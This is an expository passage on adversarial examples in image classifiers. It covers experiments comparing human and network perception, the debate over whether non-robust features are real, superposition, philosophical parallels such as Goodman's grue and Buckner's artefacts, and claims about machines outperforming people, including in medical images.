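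The altered panda is a particularly poor fit, since to us it neither resembles a gibbon nor appears to be one. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could find a gibbon in it even if they had to choose. They give two reasons to put less weight on such cases. First, the error is fragile, since slightly rotating or resizing the image usually restores the original label. Second, people may miss the perturbation because of the limits of their eyes or the screen, rather than because of how they classify what they see.

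The second reason matters for category boundaries because if the eye filters out a pattern before classification begins, people's failure to respond to it is little evidence about the human concept of a gibbon. Dujmović and colleagues reply that limited eyesight can't be the main explanation of the difference between people and networks, because changing an object's colour or pose can also make a network mislabel it, and people see those changes easily. This is convincing for visible changes, but it doesn't show whether people are sensitive to faint ones.

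### Faint perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues, who include all seven members of Elsayed's team, tested perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps, which cover the range attackers typically use. About 390 people took part in each of three main experiments, and they could look at each pair of images for as long as they liked.

Both images in a pair came from the same photograph, so the obvious content couldn't favour either one. In one experiment, the researchers might alter one copy of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and another towards "truck", then ask people which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy with the networks' higher "cat" score slightly more often than chance. Their answers for the same pairs changed systematically when the question was about trucks, so they weren't just choosing the clearer or more distorted copy.

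The other two experiments addressed other explanations. In one, both copies showed an object of the class named in the question, such as a cat. One perturbation made it more cat-like to the networks, and the other made it less so. This setup made the question more natural, but sharpening or blurring could have produced the effect. In the other experiment, the control copy carried the same perturbation flipped left to right. Across the four sizes, people chose the predicted image more often than chance, by about 3 to 5 percentage points in the first of these experiments and 5 to 7 points in the second.

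Even two brightness steps had a reliable effect. In the experiment with two different target classes, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. To see why 52% can be reliable, imagine 2,500 independent choices. If people were guessing, the percentage would typically vary by

0.5/√2,500 = 0.01,

or one percentage point, so a result of 52% would be two standard errors above chance. With more choices, the evidence that the effect exists gets stronger, but the effect doesn't get any larger. Inattention can't explain much of the gap between people and the network either. If people had clicked at random on a fifth of the trials, their rate on the rest would still be only 52.5%.

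These experiments measure what an image looks like to people, not what they believe it shows. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single altered images, participants made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. So a faint perturbation can make one of two omelette pictures look very slightly more like a cat while both still look like omelettes. A network uses the same scores to measure resemblance and to choose a label, so a perturbation can change its score for "cat" enough to change the label too.

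Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images, and they found some evidence that edges matter. People preferred perturbations from networks that use self-attention, which compares distant parts of an image directly, to those from a conventional design that builds up from small neighbourhoods. The self-attention perturbations followed edges more closely, and people's preference was weakly related to the strength of those edges. Self-attention is less like the anatomy of the visual system than the conventional design is, so the shared sensitivity probably doesn't depend on closely copying the brain's wiring.

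### Changes designed with hardened networks

The effects are far larger when researchers design the perturbation with a hardened network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, 2023) showed altered photographs to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each. That was about three times as long as in Elsayed's experiment, and no noise followed the photographs. People then chose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect.

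The researchers limited the total perturbation to 30, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the change were spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers in the image, each would change by

30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077,

or about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. Two ordinary ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on the same measure. People usually recognise a photograph despite random noise of size 30, so the researchers expected a perturbation of this size to be harmless unless something about its pattern mattered.

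Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but those from a hardened network of the same design changed about 90% of people's answers. When the researchers aimed for a particular label, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Fading in a real photograph from the intended class, within the same limit, had no such effect. Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes from one perceived category to a very different one "wormholes".

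The effect was much the same for all viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The hardened networks were still more sensitive than people, who needed a perturbation about twice as large for the same disruption. But perturbations of the same size had either no effect or a 90% effect, depending on the choice of network. This is strong evidence that hardened networks have learned some directions of change that also matter to people.

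The 90% figure counts every answer that differs from the inherited label as wrong. If most viewers now say "bird" for an altered photograph of a dog, they are wrong by that standard but right by the consensus standard. Elsayed and colleagues could call their viewers wrong by appealing to what they would say after a longer look, but we can't assume that a longer look would restore the original label here.

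The nine-button task also doesn't show whether people really took the dog for a bird, because it asked for the label that best described the image and had no option for "a dog with bird-like markings". A further result suggests that this matters. When the researchers started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the intended label 70% of the time, more often than for photographs, although the images for some classes were often unconvincing. A noise image contains no dog, so a faint resemblance to a bird can decide the answer without making anyone think that the picture shows a bird.

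An experimenter could let people take a long look at each image, then ask them which animal it most resembles and what it shows, with "nothing recognisable" and "more than one thing" among the answers to the second question. If people gave the intended label to both questions, the perturbation would have changed what the image appears to show. If they gave it only to the first, the perturbation would have changed only what the image resembles.

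Work since 2025 has extended the contrast between ordinary and hardened networks to brain activity. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) examines models that predict brain responses by reweighting the numbers inside a network. Targeted perturbations revealed brain-like directions of change in models built on hardened networks but not in those built on standard ones, which suggests that fitting a model to a brain does not by itself filter out the network's peculiarities. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues that also achieved stronger control of neural responses with hardened networks.

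Reznik and colleagues warn against concluding from such results that networks and people have the same category boundaries. A network and a person can both switch from "dog" to "bird" when an image is changed in a particular way and still disagree about many other images, as hardened networks and people did in the researchers' experiment.

### Weaknesses of a single person

All these experiments tested people on perturbations designed for something other than a human brain. Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks*, suggested that human brains might also have adversarial examples, which might exploit the peculiarities of one brain and fool nobody else. The usual attack requires full knowledge of a network's connections, and no current method can measure a person's connections in that detail. People could therefore have weaknesses of this kind that nobody has found.

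Kriegeskorte thinks adversarial examples are probably inevitable for any system that learns from limited examples and has to generalise to a vast range of inputs. The experiments with spheres make this plausible. But we can't tell from the argument how small the perturbations that fool a person would be, or whether they would still work under normal viewing. As Kriegeskorte notes, an attacker would also have to hold the image steady on the eye. Our eyes keep moving, and even a slight rotation usually spoils the panda's perturbation.

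An attack on the panda network uses that network's own gradient, but the people in these experiments saw perturbations made using other systems, which affects how we interpret their resistance. To make the comparison fairer, Gaziv and colleagues tested people against a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, rather than the network that had produced the perturbation. Perturbations from ordinary networks still had a strong effect on the second network and almost none on people. So people are less sensitive than ordinary networks to perturbations that transfer between those networks, but the experiments don't show how sensitive each person is to a perturbation made for that person alone.

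One way to search would be to build a model of someone's brain and attack the model. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Yuan and colleagues trained a network to match face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter images. The alterations influenced both monkeys and people in the predicted direction, so this method found a shared sensitivity rather than an individual one. A model of one person's brain may also have weaknesses that the person lacks, so an image that fools the model might not affect the person. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* (McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2024) found that models of human brain-scan responses are highly vulnerable to small attacks.

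Another way is to search using only the person's answers. Kriegeskorte wrote about attacks that need a network's connections, but Reznik and colleagues used an evolutionary search that needs only its outputs. Each run tried 22 images per generation for up to 500 generations, or up to 11,000 images. Their human participants took about six seconds per image, so a search of the maximum length on one person would take around 18 hours. Human answers also contain less information than a network's exact scores, and they change with practice and fatigue. Such a search would be slow and unreliable, but possible in principle.

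Disagreement alone wouldn't show that a search for images that fool one particular person had succeeded. Some people gave unusual answers even to the clearest of Fisher's drawings, which nobody had tailored to them. Convincing evidence would begin with a photograph that the person labels correctly every time. A small perturbation, found by searching on that person, would then have to change the label repeatedly, while the same perturbation flipped upside down did not. Other people would also have to give the altered photograph its original label; otherwise the search would only have found a shared illusion.

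Repetition is essential because a long search will turn up accidents. Suppose that someone presses the wrong button on 2% of trials and sees 1,000 altered photographs. About 20 will get a wrong answer by chance. If the experimenter shows each of those 20 three more times, the chance that independent slips produce three further wrong answers for any given photograph is

0.02³ = 0.000008,

or eight in a million. The repetitions should be days apart and mixed with other images, so that the person can't simply remember the earlier answer.

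Gaziv and colleagues ask which of their wormholes are common to everyone and which are specific to individuals, but their experiment can't distinguish the two. They required answers from at least two people per image and averaged the results, which tends to hide a weakness that only one person has. They also used networks to generate the perturbations, so they could find only the human weaknesses that those perturbations exposed.

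## Whether the features behind the machine's label are real

People hardly respond to the perturbations that fool ordinary networks, but those perturbations may still contain patterns that occur in real images. For example, photographs of gibbons might share a faint pattern that nobody can see. If an attacker added this pattern to a photograph of a panda and a network labelled it "gibbon", the network would be responding to a real sign of gibbons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that many adversarial examples work roughly like this.

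### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues call any rule that turns an image into a number a "feature". One feature might measure how furry an image looks, and another might measure some regularity in its finest grain. They define their terms for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and they rescale every feature f to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

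E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0,

where E is the average over images x from the population. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker changes every image in the worst permitted way:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test, but its second average is negative.

In the invented population of cats and dogs above, texture matches the animal 99% of the time and shape 90% of the time. Each feature is +1 when it points to a cat and −1 when it points to a dog, so the usefulness of texture is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and that of shape is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. If the attacker can reverse any texture but no shape, the second average is −1 for texture and still 0.80 for shape. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it favours texture. It does not favour a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that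 predicts the label equally well.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

To test whether real photographs contain useful, non-robust features, the researchers built a training set in which almost nothing else could help a network learn the labels. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training photograph, they then chose a target class, perturbed the photograph until the network classified it as the target, and replaced the original label with the target. They limited the total perturbation to 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each color value by just over two of the 255 brightness steps. A person looking at the new training set would see ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

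Finally, they trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their usual labels. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
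| Perturbed photographs, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed version is better evidence, although its scores are lower. A perturbation towards "dog" may make a picture look slightly more dog-like to people too. When the targets are random, the visible content otherwise gives no information about the label, so the network can learn from even a slight visible hint. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier using only ten features known to be robust and tested it on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score about 10%. It scored 23.5% after training on the random version, so visible features explain part of the original result for that version. After training on the fixed version, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing.

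In the fixed version, every class moves one place along the list, so all the deer get the label "dog" and all the cats get the label "deer". The new network could therefore learn to label images by shape, calling things shaped like deer "dogs", or by faint patterns. On an ordinary photograph of a deer, the first rule gives "dog", but the second gives "deer" if real deer carry the faint pattern for "deer". The network gave the usual label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time, so it had mostly learned the faint patterns. When the researchers used a hardened network to make the perturbations, the new network gave the usual label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. Small perturbations rarely change a hardened network's answer, so the new network had little to learn from except the shapes.

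In a companion experiment, the researchers used a hardened network to build training images that kept mainly the features it relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was right 48.2% of the time under a weak attack, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original photographs. Changing only the images therefore made the network more robust. The effect was much smaller when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment at the usual attack limit of 8/255 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Their network was right only 2.0% of the time under attack, compared with 61.6% for a hardened network.

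### A human measure of similarity

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". They mean that people chose the measure of similarity between the clean and altered images, and that the features that predict the label needn't conform to it. In a mathematical model with two bell-shaped classes, they show that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one that follows from how the data vary.

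Suppose we take two measurements from each image. The coarse one averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The fine one averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If we classify images by the sign of a single measurement, the coarse one is right 84% of the time and the fine one 98% of the time. If an attacker then shifts either measurement by 0.2 toward the wrong class, the coarse one is still right 79% of the time, but the fine one is right only 2% of the time. The shift is the same size in both cases, but it is only a fifth of a standard deviation for the coarse measurement and four standard deviations for the fine one, enough to move the fine measurement from the average of one class to the average of the other.

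This explains why a change that looks trivial to us can be large for a classifier that relies on fine measurements. But not every adversarial error depends on human taste. For instance, we can show by arithmetic that the network misclassifies some points on the two spheres.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Several researchers challenged the experiment in the online journal *Distill*. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network without using any predictive pattern. The method searches for a perturbation that makes the attacked network give the target label while ten other networks trained for the same task keep the original one. A pattern that predicts the target in ordinary photographs would probably influence the other networks too, so the search tends to avoid such patterns.

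The table compares these perturbations with the usual kind on CIFAR-10, using a limit of 8/255. The last two columns show the results of repeating the fixed version of the relabelling experiment.

| Perturbation | Gets the target label from a freshly trained network | New network gives the usual label | New network gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual attack | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
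| Attack designed to spare other networks | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Both attacks almost always fooled the network they were aimed at. But a new network trained on images from the second attack learned nothing about ordinary photographs, and learned the shifted labels from the visible shapes. Even with the usual attack, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the usual label, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. How much a network relies on faint patterns over visible ones therefore depends on the details of the attack.

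Nakkiran also describes a task with no fragile features. The images are either all black or all white, with a little noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple classifier can solve the task and withstand enormous perturbations. A large network was trained on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced nearly every label, including the wrong ones. A tiny perturbation then changed its answer on almost all test images. The network had been robust early in training, before it fitted the wrong labels.

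Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept both results in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They argue that fixing bugs, meaning flaws of a particular trained network, won't be enough to prevent adversarial examples, because useful, non-robust features would still be there to exploit. They say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them.

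Crawford and colleagues have since found both kinds in ordinary attacks, probably with a continuous range between them. Small perturbations were often bugs, while larger ones mostly used predictive features. The two kinds also respond differently to the random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes that the researchers used in training. After such changes, images from a standard attack kept the target label 95% of the time, while images made by a version of Nakkiran's method went back to their original label 86% of the time.

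By both signs, the panda looks more like a bug, so this famous example may be a poor illustration of the best-known theory of adversarial examples. Its perturbation was very small, and slightly rotating such an image usually restores the original label. This evidence is only suggestive, because Crawford's networks were different and had seen rotated images in training.

### Whether the information comes from the first network

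The perturbed images and their new labels both depend on a network that had already learned from correct labels. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argues that information about that network leaks into the new training set. On this view, the experiment is "distillation", in which one network learns to imitate another by training on its answers.

Wallace showed that the experiment doesn't need perturbations. A network trained briefly on CIFAR-10, with a test accuracy of 63.1%, labelled all 50,000 training photographs. Wallace then trained a new network on only the 18,768 photographs that the first network had mislabelled, using those wrong labels. The new network was trained without a single correct label, but it scored 49.7% on ordinary test images. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, for example a dress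 as an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that their theory predicts distillation of this kind. If the first network labels green pictures "frog", a new network trained on its mistakes can learn to associate green with "frog", which helps with real frogs because many of them appear against green backgrounds. The researchers also point out that their result holds when the second network has a different design, so it can't simply be copying the first network's weights. Training on a network's answers also doesn't always transfer what it has learned, since Nakkiran's perturbed images match the first network's answers too, but a network trained on them learns nothing about ordinary photographs.

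This reply supports the main result but not every conclusion people might draw from it. The clothing pictures show that a network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from images that contain none. By the same reasoning, a network's success after training on perturbed deer shows that the perturbations carry information about what the first network responds to, not that they look like anything in real photographs of dogs. We know that some of those responses also predict the labels of ordinary photographs, because the new network passed a test on photographs that neither network had seen.

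The test needs new photographs. In another of Wallace's demonstrations, a network memorised random labels for 32 points, and a second network trained only on the first one's adversarial examples recovered 23 of those labels. No feature could predict random labels for new points, so the second network had recovered only what the first had memorised.

### Other kinds of training

A pattern may predict labels only for networks that learn in a particular way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose that a real feature should be useful under several kinds of training. Besides ordinary training with labels, they used three methods that train a network on images without labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts, and removing added noise. They then attached a simple classifier to each network and measured the classifier's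 accuracy.

They trained these networks on images built to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, following the companion experiment rather than the relabelling one. They then divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. The original study's results, from labelled training alone, had given almost equal ratios of 0.85 and 0.82. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

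Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. They compare these features to a "backdoor", a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images to make a network associate it with a label.

The comparison is imperfect, because nobody planted the patterns in CIFAR-10, and they help to classify new photographs. The ratios may also be low because a network that learns without labels has no particular reason to keep a faint pattern when the image contains much stronger ones. It could therefore overlook a real pattern. The results do rule out the idea that any good learner would find these features in the images. Whether a feature has to be found by every good learner to be real depends partly on how we define "real".

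### Features stored in overlapping form

More recently, researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. They often treat each of the network's features as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. A list of 512 numbers allows only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a common ImageNet network computes 1,000 class scores from a list of this length, so the directions overlap. This overlap, called superposition, works well as long as few features are active at once.

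If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

Other active features that overlap with "gibbon" add to the gibbon reading, and the total they add is called interference. Suppose that 100 other features, which may have nothing to do with gibbons, each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.05. An ordinary photograph might fully activate three of them, which adds 0.15 to the gibbon reading. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of 0.2 adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1, as much as a real gibbon would.

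Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 numbers. When they made the features rarer, the networks overlapped them more, and attacks generally did more damage. Hardening the networks against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could neither change the overlap directly nor measure it exactly, so they used a second program that tries to separate the internal numbers into individual features. The program worked better on hardened networks, which suggests that their features overlap less. At the last stage, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. They acknowledge that other causes may contribute.

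In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues used an artificial task in which each input contains several numbers that count as evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. They recalculated the correct label after every attack and counted only attacks that left it unchanged. The perturbations closely matched the ones they had predicted from the overlap between features, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. The share of attacks that transferred between two networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike.

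These results challenge the inference that a perturbation exploits real features because it transfers between networks. If two networks store their features in similar ways, the same perturbation can fool both without containing any sign of the target class. But the similar arrangements come from correlations in the data, and Stevinson and colleagues present interference as a sufficient cause that complements the theory of non-robust features. The relabelling result still holds, but interference offers another explanation for it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a perturbation combines traces of many useful features, from which a new network can learn, though they don't test this.

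### Green, grue and evolved similarity

Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. For any robust feature, we can invent another that gives the same numbers for every image in the population but different numbers for slightly altered images. This new feature is exactly as useful but not robust at all. By this definition, then, every population has non-robust features, whatever its images are like.

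Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a less artificial construction, which mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. The mixture can count as useful and non-robust, although all its usefulness comes from the robust part. This objection doesn't apply to the relabelling experiment. If the networks had relied on such mixtures, the attack would have changed only the useless part, and the new network would have learned to associate the robust part with the wrong labels. Goh's other example, which is closer to what the theory requires, combines many weak, fragile features into one useful feature, much as a majority vote among mediocre but independent raters can be reliable.

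The invented features resemble "grue", a property from Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". A thing is grue if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours after t.

The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject the word, because "green" can be defined that way too. Let "bleen" mean blue before t or green after it. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue before t or bleen after it, and complain that our word is the one that mentions a time. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices, which may be a historical accident.

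An altered image is like an emerald after time t, when "grue" and "green" no longer agree. In ordinary photographs, the visible shape of a gibbon and the faint pattern occur together, so a learner can't tell from the photographs alone which to follow when an attacker separates them. The comparison has limits, because "grue" agrees with "green" until t by definition, whereas it is an empirical question how often two patterns in photographs occur together. We can therefore look for unaltered photographs that contain one pattern without the other.

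W. V. Quine answered Goodman that our preference comes from evolution. People notice some similarities and not others because tracking the ones they notice helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust the features that seem natural to us. It can't fully solve the riddle, because the past success of those features is itself evidence from before time t. Our ancestors also never had to identify animals in images altered by patterns computed from a network's weights.

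Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that Quine also expected mature sciences to replace our inborn sense of similarity with whatever features make their theories successful. By Quine's reasoning, scientists should use a pattern that no human can see if it leads to better predictions and control. Networks could give science a different starting point from the one evolution gave us. We therefore can't dismiss a feature just because people can't see it.

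### Real patterns, noise and artefacts

A pattern that a network responds to might be random noise or a real property of the object that people can't perceive. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that look uniform to us. Buckner thinks the debate has overlooked a third possibility, that the pattern is an artefact, meaning a reproducible pattern that comes from the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. We can infer from it that there was a bright light and roughly where, but there was no glowing disc in the scene.

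Buckner's main example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Suppose that a signal switches back and forth between −1 and 1, and we approximate it by adding smooth waves:

(4/π) × (sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …)

With five waves, the sum rises to about 1.18 just after the signal switches from −1 to 1, 1/20 of the way through the cycle. With 100 waves, it still rises to about 1.18, but only 1/400 of the way through. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the switch without removing it. The peak appears every time, so it isn't noise, and it is an excellent guide to when the signal switches. But the signal itself never goes above 1. An engineer can therefore use the peak to tell when a machine turned on, but would get a voltage 18% too high by reading it from the peak.

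The Doppler effect shows how an artefact can become good evidence once people understand it. A train approaches at 30 metres per second while sounding a horn at 440 hertz. With sound travelling at 343 metres per second, a person beside the track hears about 482 hertz as the train approaches and 405 as it leaves. Someone who takes the change for a property of the horn will conclude that the driver changed the note. Someone who knows the cause can calculate the train's speed:

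343 × (482 − 405)/(482 + 405) ≈ 30 metres per second.

The heard pitch is equally predictive for both people, but only one of them knows what it is about.

Buckner admits that artefacts are hard to define. If every pattern that depends on the observer is an artefact, colours may be artefacts too. If an artefact has to be unwanted, whether something counts as one depends on someone's purpose. J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, and one fan counted 721. The flares were part of what he meant the film to convey, but a viewer who mistook one for a phaser beam would still have misread the scene.

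One of Buckner's tests for artefacts is triangulation, which means asking the same question with several methods. If unrelated methods reveal the same pattern, it is less likely to be a product of any one of them. Li and colleagues in effect carried out such a test. The features were consistent across network designs but not across kinds of training, which makes it more likely that many of them are artefacts of training with labels. The work on superposition also supports this conclusion, since interference comes from both how a network packs its features and how those features occur in the data. Perturbations that fool only one network are closer to noise.

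Another test is whether intervening on a feature changes what it predicts. Sunlight flickering through the trees of a particular German forest reliably gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged shape that drifts across the field of vision. During that period, the aura perfectly predicted that Buckner was cycling through the forest, but medicine that stopped the aura would not have changed the trees.

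We can't apply this test to pictures just by editing them. Erasing the faint pattern from a photograph doesn't change the gibbon, but neither does erasing its ears, which are real. We would have to change the animal, the camera or the network instead, one at a time. If the pattern disappears when we switch cameras, it came at least partly from the camera. If it stays the same across cameras and backgrounds but changes with the gibbon's fur, it is a good candidate for a real property of gibbons.

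### From predictive to correct

Even if the faint pattern passes every test and is a real property of gibbon fur, it doesn't follow that the network was right to label the altered panda "gibbon". A feature can predict a label without being what the label is about. A falling barometer predicts storms, but forcing the needle down doesn't make it rain. Similarly, the attacker added a sign of gibbons to a picture with no gibbon in it.

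The relabelling experiment depends on this distinction. A feature is useful, by definition, if it correlates with the label y, and y comes from people. The new network gave the usual label to 43.7% of ordinary photographs. If the faint patterns determined which labels were correct, the usual labels couldn't serve as the test, and the score would mean that more than half of them were wrong. Ilyas and colleagues draw no such conclusion. Their claim that non-robust features matter as much as robust ones is about learning to predict the given labels, and it presupposes that those labels are the standard.

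A feature that helps a network on average can still point to the wrong label, even in an unaltered photograph. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which hardened networks do better than standard ones, and examines how non-robust features mislead the standard networks there. But ignoring these features probably loses more accuracy than it gains on ordinary photographs. In the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, the standard network labelled 95.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and the hardened one 90.8%.

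The reverse inference also fails, because a label based on an artefact can be correct. Someone who infers from a lens flare that there was a bright light outside the frame is right, although the flare is an artefact. A network might likewise identify gibbons correctly by a pattern that comes partly from the camera. We would have less reason to trust the network with a new camera, but that would not make those identifications wrong.

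Whether a feature is real matters more when people aren't the final authority on the label. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the theory to medical scans, where a tissue test may establish what a doctor can't see. Suppose a network reports a tumour because of a faint pattern, and an experienced radiologist sees nothing. If the pattern comes from the tumour, the network may well be right. If it comes from a scanner the hospital uses mainly for its sickest patients, it could predict tumours just as well in the hospital's records, but it would mislead doctors once healthy people used the same scanner. And if an attacker adds the pattern to a healthy person's scan, that person still doesn't have a tumour, even if the pattern does come from tumours in other patients.

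## Whether machine perception is better or worse than ours

Whether a machine sees better than people depends partly on what makes a label correct. A tissue test can show that a network was right about a tumour that a radiologist missed, but there is no such test for a generated picture. The answer also depends on which people we compare the machine with and how they view the images.

### Scoring above people on people's own labels

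A machine can score "above human" even when human consensus defines the correct label, because the human score often comes from one person while the labels come from many. Suppose 85% of viewers give the most common answer to each image, and that answer counts as correct. A viewer picked at random then scores 85% on average. A classifier that gives the most common answer for 90% of the images scores higher, even though most people would reject every wrong answer it gives.

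This classifier predicts the majority's answer better than one viewer does, but much less reliably than a vote among nine. If 15% of viewers disagree with the majority on each image, a nine-person vote matches the wider population 99.4% of the time. The score also doesn't show how the errors differ. A viewer who disagrees with the majority usually gives an answer that some other viewers share, whereas the classifier may give one that no person would.

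The human score also depends on how people look. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, took 960 questions about pictures from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers, so that guessing would score 50%. The benchmarks supplied the correct answers. Participants in the main online study saw the images under four conditions:

| Time to view the image | When the question appeared | Human accuracy |
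|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before and after | 81.0% |

Twenty vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words or choose between captions, were tested on the same questions. Thirteen beat the people in the first row, but only six beat the people in the last. Readers can't check for this effect in most published comparisons. Of 101 reports that introduced such benchmarks, 52 gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit.

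Even the scores in the last row aren't the best that people can do. On a benchmark that asks about small details in large photographs, people scored 60.6% with unlimited time, but the published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues suggest that some of the details may have been too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. A person who could zoom in would probably do much better. The lower score is relevant to what people can see at a fixed size, and the higher one to whether a person could do the job.

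### Sex and race in medical images

A patient's sex doesn't depend on what anyone sees in a photograph of their eye. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could identify sex from photographs of the retina with an AUC of 0.97, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. According to *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020), nobody had yet replicated the result.

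Two studies soon found the same ability, though weaker. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, used 175,825 photographs from a British health database. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives their network's AUC as 0.93 and its accuracy as 86.5%, which fell to 78.6% on photographs from another source. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used images from a varied group of clinical patients and obtained an AUC of 0.80 for photographs and 0.90 for three-dimensional scans of the retina.

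People can measure some of the differences between the images. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple statistical model that predicted sex from known features, such as the angles of the blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. Women's discs, for example, tended to be more oval. The model's AUC was 0.78 for young adults. These features probably explain part of the networks' success, but the best networks did considerably better than this model.

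Radiologists widely believe that identifying a patient's race from a medical image is almost impossible. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. The researchers define race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one, so the correct label depends on people, though not on those who look at the image.

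The researchers then tested possible explanations by trying to predict race without the images:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build combined | 0.65 at best |

None of these did nearly as well as the networks that used images. The networks also did well when Gichoya and colleagues removed the coarse structure of the X-rays until people could no longer make out any anatomy. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was almost as useful as the whole. The ability also persisted when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so differences between hospitals can't be the whole explanation.

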